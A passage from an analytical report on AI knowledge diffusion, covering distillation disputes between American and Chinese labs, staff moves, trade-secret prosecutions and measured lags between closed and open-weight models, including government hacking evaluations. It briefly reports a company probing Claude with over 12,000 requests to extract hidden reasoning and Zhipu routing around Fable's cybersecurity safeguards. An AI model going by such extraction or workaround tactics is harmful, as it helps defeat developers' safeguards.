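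The Chinese government has said more. On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also pointed to how soon Chinese models come out after American ones. A short interval makes it unlikely that a company pre-trained a model on the outputs of a rival's latest model, but it doesn't rule out late fine-tuning, since even the main reinforcement learning runs for R1 took only about 12 days.

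Chinese researchers have openly distilled American models on a smaller scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents for the story in The Straits Times. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for small Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan published a paper on a similar project in February 2026. These papers make a blanket denial hard to believe, but they don't confirm the scale that Anthropic alleges.

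In April the White House promised to share information about distillation with American companies and to consider penalties. The dispute escalated after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, but he did not publish that information, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

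Kratsios defended distillation itself. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration distinguished ordinary distillation, which makes models smaller and cheaper, from covert, industrial-scale campaigns, which it calls theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies behind such campaigns and add them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would largely cut them off from American suppliers. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether the newest Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

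The industry mainly worried that a campaign against distillation would lead to a ban on Chinese open-weight models. A group of 179 start-ups wrote to the administration on 22 July that losing these models would amount to "a tax on intelligence", The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure over China's AI surge amid 'distillation' accusations* reports. Two days later, Microsoft, Meta and other large companies called for restraint even for illegal distillation, and proposed "a legal and commercial framework rather than broad restrictions". Google and OpenAI signed the industry's letter defending open models a day after it appeared, according to the Japanese technology site @IT, although both had complained about distillation in February.

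The US government has hesitated to act on its threats. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration had still not done so by June 2026 because officials wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. In November the Commerce Department answered Reuters' questions by pointing to earlier statements, including Bessent's threat from July.

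The law is also unsettled. With some exceptions, OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a rival that does so breaks a contract. Toner thinks recreating a competitor's training data in this way could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Anthropic alleges that the resellers opened accounts with stolen payment cards, which would be a crime whatever their customers did with the answers.

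### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic claimed in February that Chinese advances depend on distillation "in significant part", and argued that this strengthens the case for restricting chip exports. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has long supported export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

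Most outside experts are more doubtful. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University centre on AI and security, told the Senate in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies. But she considers several other factors at least as important, and said that public information doesn't show how large a role distillation plays. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions but acknowledges the same limit in the public record. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, thinks the gap between K3 and the best American models is now too narrow for distillation alone to explain.

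Lambert, who has practical experience from working on Olmo, thinks distillation is becoming less important. In his podcast with Brand, he says that a few years ago a company could have got very close to the frontier by fine-tuning on a million outputs from Claude or GPT. Today such outputs prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts and makes most of its improvement. He estimates that a few samples from a leading model can gain a Chinese company a few months in one domain.

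Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues instead that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a strong model can grade the attempts of the model being trained. Lambert replied that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that using Fable or GPT-5.6 to grade them all would be far too slow and expensive.

The figures Anthropic published in September weaken that reply a little. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are several times the 20 to 40 million attempts that Lambert remembered from one developer's final run, so volume alone is no longer an obstacle. Anthropic also accuses Zhipu of using Claude to judge its models' outputs. But it says Alibaba mainly used its traffic to collect written reasoning for fine-tuning, and none of this shows that Claude's grades were better than a cheaper model's.

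Using a stronger teacher model may not help. Lambert and Brand say that the best public collection of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, an old reasoning model. Many researchers have tried to improve on it by generating the examples with a much stronger model, but they have failed and don't understand why. Lambert doesn't know whether having Claude's full reasoning would make Olmo any smarter. Chinese companies may have solved this problem, but if so, they worked out the solution themselves.

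When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax, at least, saw value in training on the newest model's answers. Companies that go to this much trouble presumably think the answers are worth having, but they may be wrong about how much they gain, or may want only to save a few weeks.

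Anybody can download open-weight models such as K3 or Zhipu's GLM family and generate as many examples as they can afford, with the full reasoning included. Lambert and Brand argue that if distillation were enough to catch up, many developers would have matched these two families by now, and they haven't. The comparison is imperfect because some of those developers have less computing power or weaker base models, but it is still among the best evidence against the idea that distillation explains most of China's progress.

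To measure properly how much a rival's outputs help, a researcher would train two copies of the same base model, one with those outputs and one without, and spend the same amount on each. DeepSeek's comparison of the two 32-billion-parameter models comes fairly close, but the teacher was DeepSeek's own model and the spending was not equal. In the disputed cases, nobody has all the information. Anthropic can count the requests but can't see what Alibaba did with the answers, and Alibaba couldn't publish its results without admitting what it did. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

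A bill that a House committee advanced in April would require the government to report on who distils American models and how. A writer in Just Security hopes such reports would also establish how much each company depends on distillation. Until that is known, the most defensible estimate is that distillation saves Chinese companies a good deal of time and money in the later stages of training, mostly on particular skills such as coding, and that they would be somewhat further behind without it. It can't replace pre-training or a company's own reinforcement learning, which take most of the computing. It also makes any measured lag between American and Chinese models harder to interpret.

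### Hiding the reasoning and withholding the model

American developers try to make distillation harder by looking for unusual patterns of use, checking customers' identities, sharing warnings with each other and changing what their models reveal. Each measure burdens honest customers, because a researcher who sends thousands of similar questions can look much like a distiller. Companies are also unsure how much antitrust law allows them to tell each other, according to Just Security.

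Hiding a model's reasoning makes good examples harder for rivals to get, because it removes the most useful part of an answer for training. OpenAI has shown only summaries of the reasoning since o1, and Anthropic now also has Claude summarise its reasoning. A rival can still train on the final answers and try to trick the model into revealing the rest. Anthropic describes one company that tested over 12,000 requests for this purpose. Most failed, but the company built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

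Withholding the whole model works much better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Restricting a single ability can also help. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. In July, British and American government testers found that K3 was significantly weaker at cybersecurity than other leading models. This is consistent with such restrictions having some effect, but there could be many other reasons.

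A company that withholds its best model also gives up the income from it, and can hardly keep that up for long if it needs the income to pay for the next model. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off access would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot more than giants with plenty of their own data. A rival can also keep using the answers it has already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

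Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now also strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers, and may even be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. Even if an American company refuses to sell its model's answers to Moonshot, it can't stop Moonshot's competitors from training on K3's outputs.

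## Staff moves, conversation and theft

A model's outputs don't show a competitor how to build one, but the developer's staff know how. They have skills that are hard to put into words, and they know unpublished facts, such as which ideas the company tried and dropped. An employee who changes jobs takes both to the new employer. An employee can tell a friend at another company a fact in conversation, but can hardly pass on a skill that way. Someone who steals documents gets only what the staff wrote down.

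### What people know that papers leave out

Large training runs often go wrong. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), Meta's paper on its copy of GPT-3, reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures. At other times the model's error shot up when it should have been falling. A faulty chip, a bad stretch of text, a software bug or too large a training step can all cause this, and each needs a different remedy. Meta's engineers recovered by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model and continuing with smaller steps. Noticing which internal readings went wrong around the time of a failure helped them choose how far back to go. A team that has never seen such a failure may spend days of expensive computing on guesses.

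The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind tacit in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), because people know more than they can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in *The TEA Set* (1974), his study of laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None of them got one working from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with somebody who had already built one, and advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

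Tacit skill probably matters less for language models than it did for the lasers Collins studied, because software is text, and anyone who has it can copy it exactly. Good engineers can also rediscover a lot by trial and error, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, though this takes time and chips.

Choosing training data takes similar judgement. Somebody has to decide which text to keep, in what proportions, and whether an improvement in a small model will also appear in a large one. Small trials can mislead, as DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning on small models did.

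Knowledge of failures is easy to pass on, but companies seldom publish it. It could be valuable because Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can draw on other companies' published work, spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. A new colleague who can explain why an idea failed at scale may save a company weeks.

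Economists call it a spillover when one company pays for research and another gains from it. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that no legal protection can give a company full control over something as intangible as information, and he named staff moves as one way it spreads. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson looked for traces of spillovers in patents in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers* (1993). They found that patents citing an earlier invention came from the same metropolitan area as that invention more often than similar patents that did not cite it. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) connected this pattern with job changes. In the chip industry, knowledge stayed local mainly in a few regions, above all Silicon Valley, and engineers who moved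 between firms helped to spread it there.

AI patents also draw most of their citations from their home country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But patents are public documents, so their citations are a poor guide to the methods AI companies keep secret.

### Companies built by people from rivals

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research. By that December, the company had published experiments on a language model with 52 billion parameters.

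The French company Mistral started in April 2023 with a similar advantage. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, where he had co-written the paper on the benefits of training smaller models on more text. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Llama at Meta. Five months later Mistral released the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model that, in the company's own tests, beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

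Neither case shows how much the founders' experience contributed, because both companies also raised a lot of money and much of the method was already public. But investors could hardly have had any reason other than the people to back them so early.

A large company can try to buy experience by hiring from its rivals. In summer 2025 Meta, which had plenty of chips but had fallen behind, hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at very high pay. It launched Muse Spark the following spring. Outsiders can't tell how much of that model came from the new staff's earlier experience and how much from Meta's spending.

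### Which way people move

Movement between the leading companies is very uneven. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic was much smaller than either company and had fewer people to lose, which inflates the ratios. Still, many engineers evidently chose a company with less computing power than Google.

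AI researchers are moving from universities to companies, which have more computing power. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index reported that 71 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011. Young researchers who want to work on the largest models have few other options, and companies also pay far better.

The most quoted recent figure on moves between countries comes from Stanford HAI, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. The underlying data, however, measure net flow (arrivals minus departures), so the fall could come from fewer people arriving, more people leaving, or both.

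The net flow into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. Both figures are twelve-month rolling averages, so they appear to be people per month. On that reading, the United States gained about 26 × 12 = 312 people in 2025, when it had some 220,000 AI authors and inventors. Even before the fall, the flow was small compared with that total. The United States still had the largest net gain of any country in the data. No other country gained more than about five people a month, and India had the largest net loss, at about 17.

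Zeki, the company that supplied the data, doesn't cover researchers in China, so these figures are of little use for studying the movement that most worries US officials. Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and suspects pay is part of the reason. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for China's lower prices, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

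Some senior people have nevertheless gone to Chinese companies. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead research on its models, and Tencent later made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. DeepSeek seems to have depended much less on such hires. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

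Departures from the leading companies spread methods much more than arrivals do. A graduate who joins OpenAI from a university in Delhi or Toronto brings talent, and perhaps a new idea, but only people who leave take OpenAI's know-how elsewhere. The fall in migration to the United States could therefore weaken American companies over time, or strengthen research in the countries where people stay, without giving any rival access to an American company's methods. When a researcher moves from a small laboratory to a leading company, that company learns what the laboratory was doing.

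### Conversation and rumour

People can also share what they know without changing jobs. AI researchers meet at conferences, keep in touch with former colleagues and often live in the same few neighbourhoods around San Francisco. Epoch AI lists gossip as one way knowledge reaches companies with less computing power. Its own article includes the rumour, heard by word of mouth, about how fast Anthropic reproduced o1's method, so outsiders were discussing Anthropic's internal schedule and its response to OpenAI. As is usual with gossip, nobody has confirmed the claim.

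Even a vague rumour can be useful. A researcher who hears that a rival has given up on tree search, or has moved a large team to reinforcement learning, learns which approaches to try first.

Eric von Hippel studied this sort of exchange among American steelmakers in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987). Engineers at competing mills often shared proprietary know-how and expected help in return. He argued that this trade made sense for the companies when the know-how was useful but not vital, and that engineers would hold back whatever gave their employer a real lead. If AI researchers behave the same way, practical tips circulate freely while the most valuable methods stay inside companies for longer, but there is hardly any systematic evidence on whether they do. Epoch AI adds that spillovers between neighbours probably favour the well-funded companies of the Bay Area, because they have the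 most neighbours with useful knowledge.

### What the law allows

California law lets an engineer leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop a person from working in a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since January 2024 the state has also applied this to agreements signed elsewhere. Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston, where employers could enforce non-compete clauses.

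Other places are stricter. Chinese law allows non-compete clauses of up to two years for senior and technical staff if the employer pays compensation. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some employees in London from joining rivals for up to a year. Many secrets about methods can go out of date in that time, though the employee keeps their skill.

In California an employer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The act forbids acquiring, disclosing or using such information by improper means. Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful, and a court can't use the act to stop someone from taking a new job merely because of what they know.

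xAI tested these limits in September 2025, when it sued OpenAI. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), xAI alleged that one engineer had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another had copied files including a recording of a meeting about future products. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to the first engineer.

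Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She accepted xAI's allegation that several employees had taken confidential information, but found no facts to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged them or that they had used the material there. "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," she wrote. xAI then added details about how OpenAI had recruited one of the engineers, Xuechen Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about past projects, and would otherwise risk a lawsuit whenever they did.

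The court did not have to decide whether anyone had stolen anything. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes as one of the hardest questions in such cases. A finished model's weights don't show which methods its developer used. If both companies use the same method, the defendant can argue that its researchers found it independently. The law works much better against people who copy files, which leaves a record, than against people who remember that an experiment failed.

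Apple's dispute with OpenAI concerns consumer devices, but it shows how many employees can move between companies. OpenAI says 400 employees have left Apple to join it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026. Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching* reports that Apple alleges, among other things, that a former vice-president told applicants to bring parts and prototypes to their interviews. OpenAI denies this, and on 27 November it accused Apple of stealing secrets through an employee who spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple. Apple denies that accusation. It also says OpenAI is under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

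### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft by an AI company's employee took place at Google. According to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

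The files described the design of Google's AI chips and networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer for training large models. They did not include the weights of any model. Much of the material concerned Google's own hardware, so a company using other chips would have had to adapt it.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding was offering investors both his experience and the plans. Prosecutors said that an intern had used Ding's identification card to make it look as though Ding was in the office while he was in China.

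In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of such proof. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that Ding had later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

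The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a serious theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In 2020 another judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski to 18 months for taking secrets from Google's self-driving car project before he went to Uber. The judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber executive sentenced*. President Trump pardoned Levandowski before he began his sentence. These penalties are small compared with what a leading AI company can pay a senior researcher.

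Both sides are appealing in Ding's case, and the government wants the espionage convictions reinstated. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

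## How many months closed models stay ahead

Papers, downloaded weights, distillation and staff moves all shorten the time it takes others to match a closed model. Researchers usually measure this time as the lag between the best closed and open-weight models. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months. Most of the variation probably comes from differences in what researchers tested and how they calculated the lag.

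### Calculating a lag

To calculate a lag, a researcher takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtracts one release date from the other. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because it puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November:

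1 September to 4 November = 64 days

On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so Raschka counted again:

1 September to 3 December = 93 days

An open-weight model took 64 days to reach Fable 5.1's level. The 93 days measure how out of date the best downloadable model was in December, and they include the 29 days since Moonshot released its weights. Neither model had changed in those 29 days, but the number rises by one every day until somebody releases a better downloadable model. Neither number predicts when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model in December, which scored 368.

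By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175. The lag also depends on the end date used. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it released the weights, so counting to the launch would cut K3's lag to 84 days.

### Why the estimates disagree

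| What the researchers compared | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 2023 to 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Length of tasks a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
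| Hacking, short tasks and long attacks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, combined index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Both estimates of general ability use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models had taken to reach each score and found an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Its headline rounded this to "around 3 months". In May 2026 it instead measured how out of date the best open-weight model was on each day of the year, so the resulting average of four months includes the waiting time between releases. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the two methods differ and four months lies well inside October's interval.

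The treatment of near-ties makes a bigger difference. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, which suggests a lag of five months. But the scores are uncertain, and the plausible ranges for the two models (148 to 159 and 151 to 161) mostly overlap. Epoch therefore recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It applied a generous rule, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

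Epoch also measures the lag from a later date than Raschka does. Suppose one closed model comes out on 1 January, a clearly better one on 1 March, and an open-weight model that equals the January model on 1 April. Raschka would count three months, from the day a closed model first reached that level, while Epoch would count one month, from the day a closed model surpassed it. These choices explain how Llama 3.1 405B could be 71 days behind in Raschka's count and level with the best closed model in Epoch's.

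Estimates of the lead differ most between public and private tests. Across 17 benchmarks with suitable data, the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so is 4 to 6 months when the test questions are public and 8 to 10 months when they are private. Developers can accidentally include public questions in the training text, or tune a model to them. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models do more of this tuning, and gives this as a reason its own estimate of four months may be too low.

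The private tests may overstate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through an outside hosting company to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this could make closed models look better. The general lag seems to be somewhat more than four months, but ten is probably too high.

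Whether the lag is growing depends a good deal on the starting date. On the 17 benchmarks, it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds that the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. V3 and R1 came out less than four weeks apart, so moving the start of a trend from V3 to R1 tends to change it from falling to rising.

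Averages also hide large differences between skills. In July 2026, human voters ranked Kimi K3 first in web design, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, so it had no lag on that test. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, it solved about 39 percent of the problems, while some closed models solved close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

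### What a month is worth

A four-month lag means a larger gap in ability when the frontier is moving faster. The best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. By 11 November it had reached 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), a rise of about 2.2 points a month. If the index kept the same scale, a follower four months behind in late 2026 was missing about twice as much recent progress as one four months behind a year earlier. The commentator thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, where he guessed that K3 was about six months behind. He thought the number of months had fallen, but that "the months are denser now".

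Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months allows a similar conversion. It rests on data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports Mozilla's finding that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The ratio between the two sides is then:

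2^(lag / doubling time) = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.7

Mozilla found that when the best closed model can handle a ten-hour task, the best open-weight model can handle one of about six hours. It also found that open-weight models were improving faster, with the length of task they can handle doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. This projection calls for caution because it rests on only two fitted curves, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

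### Hacking skills

Governments have studied the lag in hacking more closely than in most other skills, because a dangerous ability matters more once anyone can download a model that has it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

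AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In the other, the model had to break into a simulated network without help. The example AISI describes has about 20 computers and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Its final result matched that of Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months.

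AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Still, V4-Pro shows the same pattern more strongly. It was 2.2 months behind on yaroslavvb's general index and five months behind on AISI's short tasks. In the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when released.

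For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking narrowed over the following year, though it may not have narrowed further. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch's hacking index and AISI's tasks are different tests, so the two results can't establish a trend. One plausible reason for the longer lag is that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

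### The United States and China

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier. As of December 2025, when the data ends, no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about 8 months.

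China's seven-month lag is twice Epoch's estimate for open-weight models over nearly the same period, although almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the reason is that Llama, an American family, supplied some of the best open-weight models until 2024. Llama 3.1 shortened the open-weight lag but not China's. The rest of the difference comes from Epoch's method, which counted scores as ties in the comparison between countries only if they were within one point of each other. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese and about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model, so comparisons between open and closed models had largely become comparisons between China and the United States.

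Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies will narrow the gap much before 2028 or 2029, because American companies are building data centres faster and export controls limit China's supply of chips. Epoch also quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu, who said the gap may be widening.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Nearly all these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to customers, but its developer has it earlier. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Counting from the announcement would add almost four months to any lag behind o3, although the version OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced. OpenAI must have had a working model for some time before the announcement.

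Developers of open-weight models hold theirs back for a while too, so the correction depends on the difference:

real lag = measured lag + time the closed developer waited − time the open developer waited

If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, and Moonshot had K3.1 Pro one month before releasing the weights, the measured gap of 64 days would become 64 + 90 − 30 = 124 days. These waiting times are invented, because companies rarely publish the real ones. Older waiting times vary widely. By Cottier's estimate, OpenAI held back GPT-3 for about seven months, and DeepMind held back Gopher for a year.

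Some models never reach the public. Epoch AI's May 2026 data includes an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, marked as unreleased. Raschka's count covers only publicly available closed models, so it leaves out Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A company can still use such a model for its own research. Epoch expects this internal use to matter more within a few years and thinks it could widen the gap even if followers' access to chips keeps pace. If so, the actual lag could grow while the published lag stayed at four months.

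### Weights that few people can run

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, so few people can run the model on their own machines even though anyone can download it. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis' general index around September 2026, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size was only three points behind.

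People with ordinary equipment therefore wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports Epoch's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A company or a well-funded criminal group can rent the necessary chips, so its wait is closer to the shorter lag. Renting can also be cheap. AISI estimates that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 in computing with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

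### Why a short lag doesn't prove a leak

A short lag shows that capabilities spread fast, but it is poor evidence that a rival obtained secret methods. Published work, independent discovery, distillation or better chips could produce the same lag as theft.

Very short lags are, if anything, evidence against simple copying. Epoch AI notes that a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which it suggests typically takes three months. K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after Fable 5.1, so Moonshot had either started its main training before Fable 5.1 appeared or improved a model it already had, probably K3. Moonshot could still have fine-tuned the model on Claude's answers late in development.

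A long lag doesn't prove that secrets are safe, either. A company can know exactly how a rival trained its model and still lack the chips to do the same. Learning whether a method leaked requires evidence about the method that release dates can't provide, such as copied files or an unpublished technique that turns up in two places.

### Time to prepare defences

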